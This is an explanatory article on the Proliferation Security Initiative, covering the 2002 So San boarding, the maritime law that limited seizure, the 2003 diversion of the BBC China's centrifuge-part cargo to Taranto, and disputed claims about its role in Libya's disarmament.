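# The Proliferation Security Initiative, the BBC China seizure of 2003, and the interception of AI hardware

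## The So San case, the law on stopping ships, and the launch of the Initiative

The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI, or the Initiative) is a voluntary coalition of states that work together to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that can deliver them, and the materials and equipment for making either. President George W. Bush announced it in May 2003, and eleven states founded it. Members share intelligence about suspect cargoes, rehearse searches, and use their own customs, police and naval powers for interdiction, which means stopping, rerouting, searching or seizing a shipment on its way to a buyer. The coalition is not based on a treaty. A state joins, and becomes an endorsing state, by publicly accepting a short text called the Statement of Interdiction Principles, which imposes no legal duty.

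American officials have credited the Initiative with the October 2003 seizure of centrifuge parts from the BBC China, a cargo ship bound for Libya, but others have disputed this. AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, pose the same practical problem. A government can forbid their sale to certain buyers, but the chips still travel as ordinary cargo through other countries' ports and airports.

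The Initiative grew out of an embarrassing incident in December 2002, when the United States found missiles aboard the So San, held the ship for two days, and then let it go.

### The boarding of the So San

American intelligence had followed the freighter So San since shortly after it left North Korea. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2002), the president's spokesman said the government believed the ship was carrying weapons and knew it was heading for the Middle East, but did not know who the buyer was. It feared the buyer might be a hostile government or a terrorist group. Spain had warships in the area supporting American operations against terrorism, and the United States asked it to stop the ship.

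The Spanish frigate Navarra reached the So San at dawn on 9 December, near the island of Socotra in the Arabian Sea. According to the Mail & Guardian's *A full-blown diplomatic farce* (2002), the frigate fired bursts into the water ahead of the freighter, each closer than the last, but the captain kept going at full speed. Snipers then shot away the mast cables, and marines roped down to the deck from a helicopter, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported. They found 15 disassembled Scud missiles with conventional warheads under 40,000 bags of cement. Ahlström's legal study *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2005), published in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also lists 23 containers of nitric acid, which rocket engines use as an oxidizer. The ship's cargo manifest listed neither the missiles nor the acid.

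The Spaniards handed the ship over to the Americans, who escorted it towards their base on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. Yemen then wrote to Washington to protest, saying it had bought the missiles for its own defence and wanted them delivered. But Yemen had promised the United States in 2001, and again in August 2002, to stop buying missiles from North Korea. According to Kerr's *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles*, Yemen answered that the contracts were older than the promises. Vice President Dick Cheney telephoned Yemen's president, Secretary of State Colin Powell telephoned its foreign minister, and on 11 December the United States released the ship. The missiles reached Yemen three days later.

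North Korea called the boarding piracy and demanded an apology and compensation. The Spanish authorities were perplexed because they had apparently thought an undeclared cargo was reason enough to hold a ship. The White House had just published a national strategy in which interdiction was a critical part of the fight against weapons of mass destruction, yet Fleischer had to tell reporters that there was authority to stop and search the So San but "no clear authority to seize" what it carried.

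### Who may stop a ship, and where

A state's power over a foreign ship shrinks with distance from its coast. Most of the rules are in the Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982). The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts its rules on navigation as customary law, which binds states through long and general practice.

In port, a coastal state has nearly the same authority as on land. *Sailing Into Uncharted Waters* (Persbo and Davis, 2004), a study for the British American Security Information Council, describes how the North Korean steamer Ku Wol San docked on India's west coast in June 1999 to unload sugar. It was due to call at Karachi and Malta afterwards. Indian officials searched the hold, found missile components, blueprints and instruction manuals, and confiscated the cargo. They later explained that carrying declared military goods to a third country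 would have broken no Indian customs law, and that the offence was the false manifest. The So San also had a false manifest, but it was in the middle of the Arabian Sea, where no state's customs law applied to it.

The territorial sea extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state is sovereign there, but Article 17 of the Convention gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage. They may sail through, without stopping unnecessarily, so long as they do not harm the coastal state's peace, good order or security. Article 19 lists the activities that make passage non-innocent, including weapons practice, spying, fishing and serious pollution. It does not list carrying missiles or centrifuge parts to somebody else. The United States had itself agreed with the Soviet Union in 1989 that the list is exhaustive, because both navies wanted free movement for their own nuclear-armed ships.

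Commentators disagree about how far this restricts a coastal state. Persbo and Davis think that a state which has made trafficking in such weapons a crime may usually stop a foreign ship in its own territorial waters. Ahlström reads the list of subjects on which a coastal state may make rules for passing ships as excluding non-proliferation. But the list, in Article 21, includes customs, which gives some support to Persbo and Davis's view. Much also depends on how countries read the Convention's provision that a coastal state "should not" use its criminal jurisdiction on a ship passing through, with exceptions for crimes whose consequences reach the coast and for drug trafficking. Common-law countries tend to treat "should not" as a matter of courtesy, while civil-law countries tend to treat it as a binding rule.

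Between 12 and 24 miles, a state may claim a contiguous zone, where it can act to prevent or punish breaches of its customs laws. It can stop a suspect cargo there only if the cargo is going to or coming from its territory, which excludes ships that are just passing by. Further out, to 200 miles, the coastal state has rights over fish, minerals and other resources, but the rules for stopping a weapons shipment are effectively those of the high seas.

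On the high seas the governing rule is Article 92. A ship sails under the flag of one state, the flag state, where it is registered, and save in exceptional cases it is subject to that state's jurisdiction alone. A foreign warship that wants to board needs the flag state's permission or one of the grounds in Article 110. These are reasonable suspicion that the ship

- is engaged in piracy;
- is engaged in the slave trade;
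- is making unauthorized broadcasts, where the warship's own state has jurisdiction over them;
- has no nationality;
- has the same nationality as the warship, whatever flag it shows.

Weapons trafficking as such has never been on the list. States can add to the list by treaty, as they have for drug smuggling. Some have also claimed a right to stop ships in self-defence. In the late 1950s and 1960s, France stopped ships it suspected of taking arms to Algeria, and the flag states objected strongly.

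The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Tanker Boardings Appear Consistent with International Law*, an opinion piece, applies these rules to two recent American operations. In December 2025 the United States intercepted the tanker Centuries with the authorization of Panama, its flag state. In January 2026 it boarded the Marinera, which it had first treated as stateless. The Marinera's crew had painted a Russian flag on the hull while crossing the Atlantic, but under Article 92 a ship cannot change flags during a voyage without a real change of owner or registry.

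Aircraft come under a separate treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. A state has complete sovereignty over the air above its territory and may order a civil aircraft to land for inspection. An amendment adopted after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner prohibits firing on an aircraft that refuses. Ahlström notes that, in practice, most seizures of air cargo happen at customs, before the plane leaves.

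### Why the search was lawful and a seizure was not

American officials said that the So San flew no flag when the Navarra found it, and that its name and nationality markings had been obscured. That was enough to justify boarding it under Article 110. To find out what a suspect ship is, a warship may send an officer to check the ship's papers and may search further if doubts remain. If the suspicion proves unfounded, the ship is entitled to compensation.

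Keeping the cargo needs a separate legal ground. The Convention expressly allows states to seize pirate ships and the property on board, but it has no similar provision for stateless ships. Some lawyers hold that any state may enforce its own laws against a stateless ship. That argument would have been weak for the So San, because Ahlström reports that the ship was on Cambodia's register, and sources differ on whether it was flying the Cambodian flag. Even if the ship had plainly been stateless, the Americans would still have had to identify a law that the sale had broken.

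They could not find one. Yemen is a sovereign state, and no treaty barred it from buying Scuds. Neither Yemen nor North Korea belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of supplier states that restrain their missile exports. Yemen's promises to Washington were a diplomatic matter, and at the briefing Fleischer would not say that Yemen had broken them. The doctrine of contraband, which lets a warship seize arms bound for an enemy, applies only in war.

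There were also political reasons to release the missiles. Yemen was a partner in the American campaign against terrorism, and it gave assurances that it would not pass them on. Fleischer said that a shipment to a "rogue" regime would have been a different matter. He had a legal point in the case of Iraq, one likely destination, because the Security Council had banned arms sales to it since 1990. Washington seems to have lacked a good legal ground for seizure and, once it knew the buyer, to have had no strong reason to look for a weaker one.

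The gap was wider than Fleischer suggested when he called the rules on missiles less stringent than those on nuclear, chemical and biological arms. As Ahlström points out, neither the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the Biological Weapons Convention has any provision on legal assistance between states, and neither is a basis for seizing goods from a foreign ship at sea. Both treaties, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, also protect trade in much of the equipment that a weapons programme needs.

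### Export controls, dual-use goods and centrifuges

Complete missiles are an unusual cargo. Most of what a weapons programme buys abroad is dual-use goods, which have civilian as well as military uses: pumps, valves, special steels, chemicals, metal tubes. Governments regulate this trade through export controls, national rules that require firms to get a licence before sending listed goods to certain buyers or countries. The lists come largely from groups of supplier states such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Customs officials can usually confiscate goods that lack the required licence. In the early 2000s, controls were weaker once goods had left the country that made them. Persbo and Davis found that most national laws covered goods made in a country and exported from it, but not foreign goods passing through. Sellers can exploit this gap by transshipment, which means moving cargo from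 one carrier to another at an intermediate port or airport. This also hides where the goods came from and where they are going. But transshipment brings the cargo into a port, where the authorities have full power to search it. British officials told Persbo and Davis that they expected the vast majority of interdictions to take place in key transfer ports rather than at sea.

The goods at issue in the Libyan case were parts for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and bombs typically use about 90 per cent. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas very fast in a tall, thin cylinder. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre a little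 richer in uranium-235. The gain in one machine is small because the two isotopes differ in mass by only about one per cent, so engineers pipe machines together in cascades, each stage feeding the next. Each machine also handles very little gas. Enriching enough natural uranium for a single bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and an early machine delivers perhaps two to five units a year. One bomb would therefore take between 1,000 and 2,500 machines running for a year without breakdowns, and a programme that wants more bombs, or wants one sooner, needs several thousand. Because every machine contains dozens of precisely made parts, a buyer has to place large orders, often with foreign firms, and large orders are easier to notice and interrupt.

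Governments were interrupting such orders before the Initiative existed. In April 2003 a French freighter, the Ville de Virgo, was carrying 214 aluminium tubes from Germany towards North Korea. Tubes of this kind have many industrial uses but can also serve as centrifuge parts. French authorities received intelligence about the cargo, and the tubes got no further than the Egyptian port of Damietta, according to DW's *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (2003). That October the head of the German company Optronic went on trial in Stuttgart. Prosecutors argued that the tubes were for North Korea's nuclear weapons programme.

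Bush announced the Initiative about a month after this interception, which had not required any government to have new legal powers. France had authority over the ship as its flag state, Egypt had authority as the port state, and the offence was under German export law. The So San had been a much harder case because it showed no flag, was on the open sea, and carried goods that the buyer was entitled to.

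### From Kraków to Paris

Bush announced the Initiative on 31 May 2003 in the courtyard of Wawel Castle in Kraków, in a short passage of a long speech about the Atlantic alliance. In the White House's *Remarks by the President to the People of Poland* (2003), he called for "the means and authority" to seize weapons of mass destruction and their parts on the way to a buyer, and said that the United States and close allies had begun work on "new agreements" for searching planes and ships. The So San case plainly influenced this passage. Ahlström reads it as an admission that the authority did not yet exist, and notes that Bush left "suspect cargo" and "illegal weapons" undefined.

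The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2003) names the eleven founding states: Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their officials met in Madrid in June, in Brisbane in July and in Paris at the start of September. The talk in Kraków had been of acquiring authority, but by Brisbane the participants were promising to act consistently with existing domestic and international law, and the question had become how much they could do with the powers they already had.

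A senior American official quoted by Persbo and Davis said the Initiative would concentrate on activities that did not require additional laws, new treaties or a trip to the Security Council. The official gave the example of Japan, which could not stop transfers of money on North Korean ships but had discovered that it could inspect the ships for safety.

A non-binding text made sense because changing the Convention on the Law of the Sea would have taken years and needed the agreement of states that distrusted the idea. The text could be ready by the autumn, and in most countries it would not have to go through parliament.

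### The Statement of Interdiction Principles

The Proliferation Security Initiative issued its Statement in Paris on 4 September 2003. The Statement is about three pages long and has four numbered commitments, all subject to the condition that participants act in ways "consistent with national legal authorities and relevant international law and frameworks". Ahlström is uneasy about the word "relevant" because outsiders could take it to mean that the participants will decide for themselves which law applies.

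The first commitment is to take "effective measures", alone or with others, to interdict shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their delivery systems and "related materials" to or from states or groups "of proliferation concern". There is no list of such states. "The PSI participants involved" in a case judge which countries or groups are developing, acquiring or trading in such weapons, and they can make this judgment whether or not the country has broken a treaty.

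The second commitment is to adopt streamlined procedures for exchanging information quickly, keep one another's secrets, and set aside resources for interdiction. The third is to review their national laws, strengthen them "where necessary", and work to strengthen international law "in appropriate ways". A government that reviewed its laws and tried but failed to improve them would still have met this third commitment.

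The fourth commitment contains the operational part, six specific actions, and a second qualifier sits on top of these. Participants undertake them only "to the extent their national legal authorities permit" and consistently with their international obligations. The six are:

1. Not to transport such cargoes or help to transport them, and not to let anyone under their jurisdiction do so.
2. To board and search ships flying their own flag, in their own waters or beyond the territorial sea of any other state, on reasonable suspicion, and to seize what they find. They may do so on their own initiative or when another state asks and shows good cause.
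3. To "seriously consider" letting other states board and search their ships, and seize such cargoes, "under the appropriate circumstances".
4. To take "appropriate actions" to stop and search suspect ships in their internal waters, territorial seas and contiguous zones, to seize such cargoes, and to set conditions on ships entering or leaving port, such as a search before entry.
5. To require suspect aircraft crossing their airspace to land for inspection, or to refuse them passage in advance.
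6. To inspect suspect ships, aircraft and other transport where their own ports or airfields serve as transshipment points, and to seize such cargoes.

Nearly all of this restates powers that states already had. A flag state could always search its own ships, and a port state could search ships at its docks. The text is useful because states promise to use those powers when another government asks, and many governments that could search a container had not regularly done so for others before.

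The fourth action on the list, which deals with ships in coastal waters, raises the most legal problems. It covers internal waters, the territorial sea and the contiguous zone in one sentence, though a state's powers differ greatly between them, and Ahlström concludes that applying it could conflict with the right of innocent passage. The ban on transport has a more practical weakness, because nobody defined "related materials". A criminal court would want to know which valves and tubes are illegal before convicting a shipping agent.

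The founders' only undertaking on foreign ships on the high seas was to "seriously consider" consenting to boarding, evidently because they saw that the law would not allow more. If the So San had sailed again in October 2003, the legal position would have been much the same. Cambodia was not a participant and had made no such undertaking, Yemen was still entitled to buy Scuds, and a Spanish captain would still have had grounds to search under the cement but not to seize the missiles. To remedy this, the United States went on to pursue separate treaties with flag states that would speed up permission to board.

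### "An activity, not an organization"

American officials often described the Initiative as "an activity, not an organization". It has no secretariat, headquarters or common budget, and no member has a duty to act on another's request. Boese writes in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* that the Initiative does not legally empower or oblige countries to do anything they could not do before. The few governments that have the intelligence, registered the ship or control the port carry out each interdiction under their own laws and at their own expense.

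The Initiative is a set of working practices. At a meeting in Lisbon in March 2004, the participants asked newcomers to endorse the Statement publicly, review their own laws, identify ships, aircraft or agencies they could contribute, provide a point of contact for urgent requests, and be willing to join exercises and real operations. Stephen Rademaker, then an American assistant secretary of state, told Boese that the Initiative "establishes patterns of communication and cooperation between governments". This modest claim is hard to test because the participants also decided not to publish the interdictions they carried out.

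The exercises, by contrast, were public. The participants held 13 by the end of 2004, seven of them at sea. One of the largest was Deep Sabre, which Singapore hosted from 15 to 19 August 2005. MINDEF's *Singapore hosts Proliferation Security Initiative Exercise* (2005), from the country's defence ministry, reports that about 2,000 people took part, from the armed forces, coast guards, customs services and other agencies of 13 countries. It calls Deep Sabre the seventeenth such exercise and the first in Southeast Asia. The U.S. Department of State's *Singapore Hosts Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) Interdiction Exercise (DEEP SABRE)* (2005) counts it as the eighteenth. There is no official count because the Initiative has no secretariat. Pioneer's *S'PORE HOSTS BIG PSI EXERCISE* (2005), in the magazine of Singapore's armed forces, lists ten ships and six patrol aircraft, and includes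 Russia among the participants.

In the scenario, a merchant ship, played by the MV Avatar, was carrying an illegal cargo of dual-use chemicals in the South China Sea. Ships and aircraft from several countries searched for it, found it and followed it. The force then asked the master to go into port voluntarily for a search, but the master refused. The flag state, when asked, consented to a boarding and to taking the ship to Singapore. Singaporean naval divers boarded first and secured the vessel. Specialists in chemical, biological and radiological hazards then made a preliminary search with officers of the Japan Coast Guard and the Australian customs service. When they found signs of a suspicious cargo, the force escorted the ship to Singapore. The last phase took place on 18 August at the Pasir Panjang container port. Pioneer describes the hazard specialists and customs officers inspecting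 the suspect shipment on the quayside.

The sequence follows the law of the sea closely. The interceptors first ask the master to change course voluntarily, seek the flag state's permission if the master refuses, and leave the thorough search for port, where the legal power is greatest. The test was also lenient, because the organisers had written the flag state's consent into the script. The So San affair had shown how much depends on having a flag state to ask and a law that the cargo has broken.

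## How the BBC China was stopped

Ten months after the So San affair, the United States and its partners stopped the BBC China and avoided the same legal problems by getting the ship into a friendly port before anyone boarded it. They kept the operation quiet for almost three months, until the Wall Street Journal reported it on 31 December 2003. Two weeks later, the opposition politician Michael Ancram asked in Parliament what part British officials had played, and the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, declined to give details (Hansard, 2004). The public account comes from officials' briefings, later interviews with intelligence officers and a Malaysian police inquiry, which conflict on several points.

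### Intelligence from inside the supply network

The centrifuge parts came from a black-market network around Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's enrichment programme. The CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, had spent years infiltrating it. In a podcast interview, Spyscape's *Special Relationships, Part 3*, Jim Lawler, who led the CIA team, dates the start of the operation to late 1997 or early 1998. His team set up companies abroad that appeared to sell goods for weapons programmes, and within a few months members of Khan's network came to do business with them. Britain's signals intelligence agency intercepted the network's emails and phone calls, which helped the two services decide whom to recruit. By April 2000 British intelligence had unconfirmed signs that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to Libya.

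The agencies had reasons to wait before acting on what they knew. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), which draws on interviews with nine former American, British and international officials, describes the dilemma facing George Tenet, the CIA's director. If the agency moved against one part of the network too early, it would lose sight of the rest, and the suppliers could regroup. If it waited, equipment might reach a customer, and some of it did.

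In late September 2003 the two services learned that a freighter was taking thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya, according to American officials quoted in HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*. Michael Smith, a writer on intelligence, told Spyscape that the tip came from an MI6 agent inside the network. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer at the Malaysian factory that made the parts, also had links to Western intelligence. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* notes that Swiss prosecutors date his formal relationship with the CIA to 2003, though he may have been a reluctant source earlier. Tinner has said he falsified some of the components. The institute is sceptical, because in March 2002 he was insisting on quality control and his family was making a good deal of money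 from the work. Smith's informant may well have been someone other than Tinner, since the informant worked for MI6.

Stopping the ship would show Khan, a national hero in Pakistan, that someone had penetrated his network, so Bush and Tenet approached President Pervez Musharraf first. On 25 September, in a New York hotel, Tenet showed Musharraf blueprints and drawings that the CIA had stolen from Khan. The BBC China reached Italy about eight days later.

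### From Shah Alam to Dubai

Malaysia learned of the affair only on 10 November, when CIA and MI6 officers visited its Special Branch. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), which summarises the resulting inquiry, gives the fullest public description of how the parts were made and what was in the containers.

The factory, in Shah Alam, belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a firm with about 30 permanent staff that machined parts for cars and for the oil and gas industry. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who worked closely with Khan, gave it a single order worth about 13 million ringgit (about $3.4 million at the time). The staff believed the parts were for oil and gas equipment. Tinner, whom Tahir had sent as a technical consultant, took back the drawings for each component when it was finished and erased the copies on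 the factory's computers, saying he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file with him.

SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium tube and bar from the Singapore subsidiary of a German metals firm, Bikar. The police, who were defending a Malaysian company, stressed that this material was not subject to export controls and that the factory's managers did not know what they were making. But the Institute for Science and International Security has published a Bikar invoice of June 2002, addressed to Tinner at SCOPE, that lists high-strength tube as well as ordinary aluminium. The high-strength tube was suitable for the rotors of an older type of centrifuge, and tube of this kind is on nuclear control lists.

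The Malaysian factory sent its output to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. Because the goods were transshipped there, the factory's delivery notes name trading and electrical companies in Dubai, and the police found no document that mentioned Libya. Tahir then had the goods loaded on the BBC China. According to *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, they were from the fourth consignment and were still in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo on them.

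American officials told reporters that the cargo was not listed on the ship's manifest, but Tobey and an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (2004) report that it listed the containers as "used machine parts". The second version is more specific and probably right. The officials may have meant only that the manifest did not list centrifuges.

### The change of course

The BBC China sailed from Dubai through the Suez Canal and into the Mediterranean. American and British officials had already told the German government what was on board, because the ship's owner, BBC Chartering & Logistic, was a German company. German officials contacted the firm, and it agreed to send the ship to an Italian port. Officials later called the company "extremely cooperative". The ship changed course shortly after leaving the canal, less than two days from docking in Libya, and made an unscheduled call at Taranto,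 on the heel of Italy.

DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004) reports that an American warship escorted the freighter into port. VOA's *US Says Libyan-Bound Nuclear Equipment Seized* (2003) describes a naval operation led by the United States, and American officials confirmed a newspaper account of it as "essentially correct." The U.S. Naval Institute's article mentions only the call to the owner, even though the Institute has a professional interest in naval matters. An escort is quite plausible, but in DW's account it came after the company had agreed to help, so the warship would have been there to watch the freighter, not to force it into port.

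Tobey dates the ship's arrival to 3 October. RUSI dates it to 4 October, which is also the date the Malaysian police give for the search. The ship may have arrived on the evening of the 3rd.

Accounts also differ on who ran the unloading. In one version, which RUSI repeats, American and Italian officials gave the captain a list of container numbers, and American military trucks took those containers to a guarded warehouse nearby. The Mail & Guardian, carrying a report from The Guardian, says Italian officials impounded the cargo and then passed it to the Americans. DW says American investigators made the seizure. These versions are compatible if the Italians supplied the legal authority while the Americans supplied the trucks and knew which containers they wanted. Five 40-foot containers came off the ship, and the authorities let it go. It was still trading a year later, when it ran aground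 on the South African coast, according to The Maritime Executive's *Notorious Vessel Goes Aground off South Africa* (2004).

### The flag, and whose consent was needed

VOA called the BBC China German-registered, and Ancram, speaking in Parliament, called it German-flagged, as do Tobey and RUSI. The U.S. Naval Institute's article, citing the shipping company's own web page for the ship, says that it had a German owner but flew the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state. The company's page is the best evidence available because a company knows where its ships are registered, but it was consulted in 2004, and the ship could have changed registry since October 2003. It was ordinary for a German-owned ship to fly a foreign flag, since many shipowners use a flag of convenience, the registry of a country that accepts foreign-owned ships. Journalists could easily have taken the owner's nationality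 for the ship's. Tobey himself, when he explains why German consent mattered, describes Germany as the place where the owners resided.

The difference matters because only the flag state can normally permit a boarding on the high seas. Germany was one of the Initiative's founders. If the ship had flown the German flag, the German navy could have boarded it anywhere outside other countries' territorial waters, or Berlin could have let the Americans do so. Antigua and Barbuda had not promised in October 2003 even to "seriously consider" a boarding request. It does not appear on the U.S. Naval Institute's list of the coalition's members in 2004, but the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2011) shows that it had joined by March 2011.

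A boarding party also could not have treated Antigua's silence as consent. In a later dispute over the Turkish ship Roseline A, Germany argued that Turkey's failure to reply amounted to tacit consent. A commentary on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog rejects this argument on the ground that a state must establish consent and may not presume it.

Two consents were enough to stop the ship without Antigua's permission, because nobody boarded it at sea. Officials quoted by HeraldNet said the boarding took place in Italy.

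The first consent was the owner's. A shipping company may send its own vessel to a different port without a government's approval. Until the ship reached Italian waters, it was a merchant vessel following its owner's instructions. An American warship alongside would not have changed this, since warships are also free to sail the high seas as long as they do not interfere with the other ship.

The company's consent was legally voluntary, but it had little choice. Once officials had told it what was in the containers, delivering them would have meant knowingly carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. German prosecutors were taking such cases seriously, as the Optronic trial showed that same month.

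Italy gave the second consent. As the port state, it could search the BBC China regardless of the ship's flag and could let American officials help.

It is less clear which Italian law the officials used to keep the containers. The manifest offered an obvious ground because it described thousands of newly made components as "used machine parts". The Ku Wol San's false manifest had given India a similar ground in 1999. Libya also could not easily demand delivery, as Yemen could for its lawful purchase, because doing so would have meant admitting that the parts were for a secret enrichment programme.

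### The cargo

The Malaysian police listed the following aluminium parts from the five containers.

| Part | Number seized |
|---|---|
| Positioner | 10,549 |
| Flange | 4,525 |
| Casing | 2,208 |
| Molecular pump | 2,208 |
| Crash ring | 2,208 |
| Top end | 1,680 |
| Stationary tube | 1,056 |
| Top spacer | 608 |
| Clamp holder | 400 |

The listed parts add up to 25,442 pieces, and the police presented the list as a selection. The casing is the outer shell of a centrifuge. The molecular pump helps keep a vacuum between the casing and the spinning rotor, so that friction with the gas does not slow the rotor. Three kinds of part appear in the same quantity, 2,208, which suggests that the network was packing sets for about that many machines.

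Libya had ordered far more than that. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004), a report by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear inspectors, records Libya's statement that it had ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a type the agency calls the L-2. The IAEA's August report of the same title confirmed that Khan's network had arranged the production and delivery of parts for that number. RUSI estimates that a plant of this size would need about a million parts, roughly a hundred for each machine. At two to five separative work units per machine a year, the plant could have enriched enough uranium for four to ten bombs annually.

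The five containers held casings for a little over a fifth of the planned machines, but only about 2.5 per cent of all the parts, going by the police list. American officials valued the cargo at tens of millions of dollars. That is hard to reconcile with the $3.4 million that SCOPE was due for all four consignments, unless the officials were counting what Libya paid. Khan's prices were high. Tenet recalled that the CIA thought Khan had charged the Libyans $100 million, and that the Libyans replied they had understood the price to be $200 million.

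Much of the order had already reached Libya. L-2 parts began to arrive in December 2002, the month SCOPE began delivering to Dubai, and a large number had arrived by the end of 2003. These presumably included the first three consignments from Shah Alam.

### What Libya still lacked

Libya had two complete L-2 centrifuges, which had arrived for testing in September 2000, but the parts it had received under its order for 10,000 more were all stationary. They were still in unopened boxes when inspectors saw them in January 2004. The parts on the Malaysian list were stationary as well. Each machine also needs a rotor, the spinning cylinder, which in this design is made of a very strong alloy called maraging steel. The rotor must be almost perfectly straight and balanced, or it will shake itself to pieces at full speed. Even if the BBC China had docked in Libya as planned, the country would probably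 still have been unable to assemble a single machine from the order.

Libya had made more progress with the L-1, an older and less efficient centrifuge. It acquired 20 complete L-1 machines and most of the components for 200 more, but not the rotors and magnets. In 2002 it carried out two successful high-speed tests, which it declared were done without uranium.

A working plant would also have needed uranium hexafluoride gas. Libya said the network had agreed to supply 20 tonnes, but Libya received only three cylinders, which could hold about 1.65 tonnes in total. Libya had also bought a uranium-processing plant, but the supplier never delivered the section that would have made the gas. A shipment of equipment for handling the gas in the centrifuge plant never arrived either. Libyan engineers had travelled to another African country to study a full set of supporting equipment for the 10,000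 centrifuges, and the set was still there when Libya gave up the programme.

The seizure therefore interrupted a large purchase while Libya was still some way from enriching uranium, and Libya needed more than the contents of the five containers to build a bomb. The cargo could still have been important, because a supplier can send the hardest parts last.

### What the search missed

In March 2004, five months after the seizure and three months after Libya publicly renounced its weapons programmes, another container of L-2 components arrived in the country. The IAEA wrote in a footnote to its May report that the container had "escaped the attention" of the authorities that seized the ship. Libya told the inspectors about the container, which was soon on its way out of the country.

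The footnote does not make clear where the container had been in October. The Mail & Guardian reported that it stayed on board the BBC China and sailed on to Libya, and Arms Control Today cites IAEA officials as saying that it was on the same ship. A Reuters report in the Business Recorder, however, describes the components as a separate shipment that Western intelligence had failed to notice. It quotes an expert familiar with the investigation, who said that they had been assembled in Turkey and sent through Dubai.

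The timing supports Reuters's account, since the BBC China was two days from Libya in October and the container took another five months to arrive. The container may have come from Turkey, travelled on the BBC China from Dubai and then been kept somewhere else, but its whereabouts for most of the winter would still be unexplained.

Tahir told the Malaysian police about two more deliveries. He claimed that the BBC China also carried aluminium castings and a dynamo from a Turkish supplier, meant for a workshop where Libya planned to make its own centrifuge parts, and that the authorities at Taranto let these goods through. He also said that two weeks after the seizure he sent electrical cabinets and voltage regulators from another Turkish supplier through Dubai, and that they reached Libya without trouble. Tahir was a suspect with reasons to shift attention to others, and the police, who had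 an interest in defending a Malaysian factory, readily repeated claims that made the operation look selective. Still, his story fits the IAEA's finding that at least one container got past the authorities.

### What the operation depended on

An ordinary customs inspection would probably not have caught this cargo. The Malaysian police showed photographs of the seized parts to specialists at the country's nuclear licensing board and its nuclear research institute. The specialists knew what centrifuges were but could not say for certain that the parts belonged to one. The board replied that the parts would fit many industrial or even household devices. An Italian officer who opened a box at random would have seen aluminium rings and tubes, roughly what the manifest listed. The officials at Taranto needed to know the ship, the container numbers and the purpose of the goods in advance, and that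 information came from people inside the network. When the agencies had no such information, as seems to have happened with the March container, the goods arrived.

The owner's help mattered just as much. If the company had refused, the only options would have been to ask Antigua and Barbuda for permission at very short notice or to board without it. The U.S. Naval Institute's article warns that owners will not always help, and argues that the coalition should be ready to stop the ships of uncooperative states at sea. It illustrates the coalition's limited reach with figures for the world's 20 largest merchant fleets in July 2003. Coalition members had 3,261 ships under their flags and controlled 11,893 through ownership, or 41.5 per cent of the world's merchant ships.

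The article treats both numbers as disappointing, but the gap between them also suggests why the approach to the BBC China worked. A government that telephones shipowners can reach more than three times as many ships as one that relies on its own register. Calling the owner works best with companies that have a reputation and an office in a member country. It would be of little use against a ship owned by the government selling the weapons, or against a captain as defiant as the So San's.

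The operation also needed a port that would take the ship. Italy was a founding member of the Initiative, and its government was willing to hold another country's cargo based on foreign intelligence and to keep quiet about it afterwards. The freighter could reach the Italian port of Taranto without a long detour. There was little time to find an alternative, because the containers would have been in Libya within two days of the German officials' call to the company.

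## Whether the Initiative stopped the ship, and whether the seizure disarmed Libya

Once the story was public, American officials made two claims about the BBC China, either of which could be true without the other. They said that the Initiative had stopped the ship, and that losing the cargo had pushed Libya into giving up its weapons programmes, a decision Libya announced on 19 December 2003.

### The official claims

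On 31 December 2003 a State Department spokesman, Adam Ereli, said the operation showed that the Initiative was "robust" and "producing results". HeraldNet reported that officials briefing reporters that day called it the coalition's first interdiction, though one added that it was also a success for the allies, especially the Germans and Italians. Boese collected the statements that followed. In February 2004 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said the Initiative had already proven its worth by stopping the shipment. In September 2004 John Bolton, the undersecretary of state for arms control, said the seizure had played "a major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision. On 27 May 2005 Rice, by then secretary of state, still called the seizure a very important success of the Initiative.

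Some of these statements were careless. Rice said in May 2005 that the cargo came from North Korea, but Khan's network had sent it from Malaysia through Dubai. Bolton once dated the seizure to late October, which would put it after the first Western weapons experts reached Libya. Paula DeSutter, the assistant secretary for verification, said Libya let "the first Americans" into the country after the seizure, but a CIA officer had met Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, in Tripoli a month earlier.

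Most of the State Department did not know about that meeting, because the White House was running secret talks with Libya through the CIA. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on the negotiations, Bolton learned of the deal only after Libya had announced it. He therefore had no first-hand knowledge of why Qaddafi had agreed to it.

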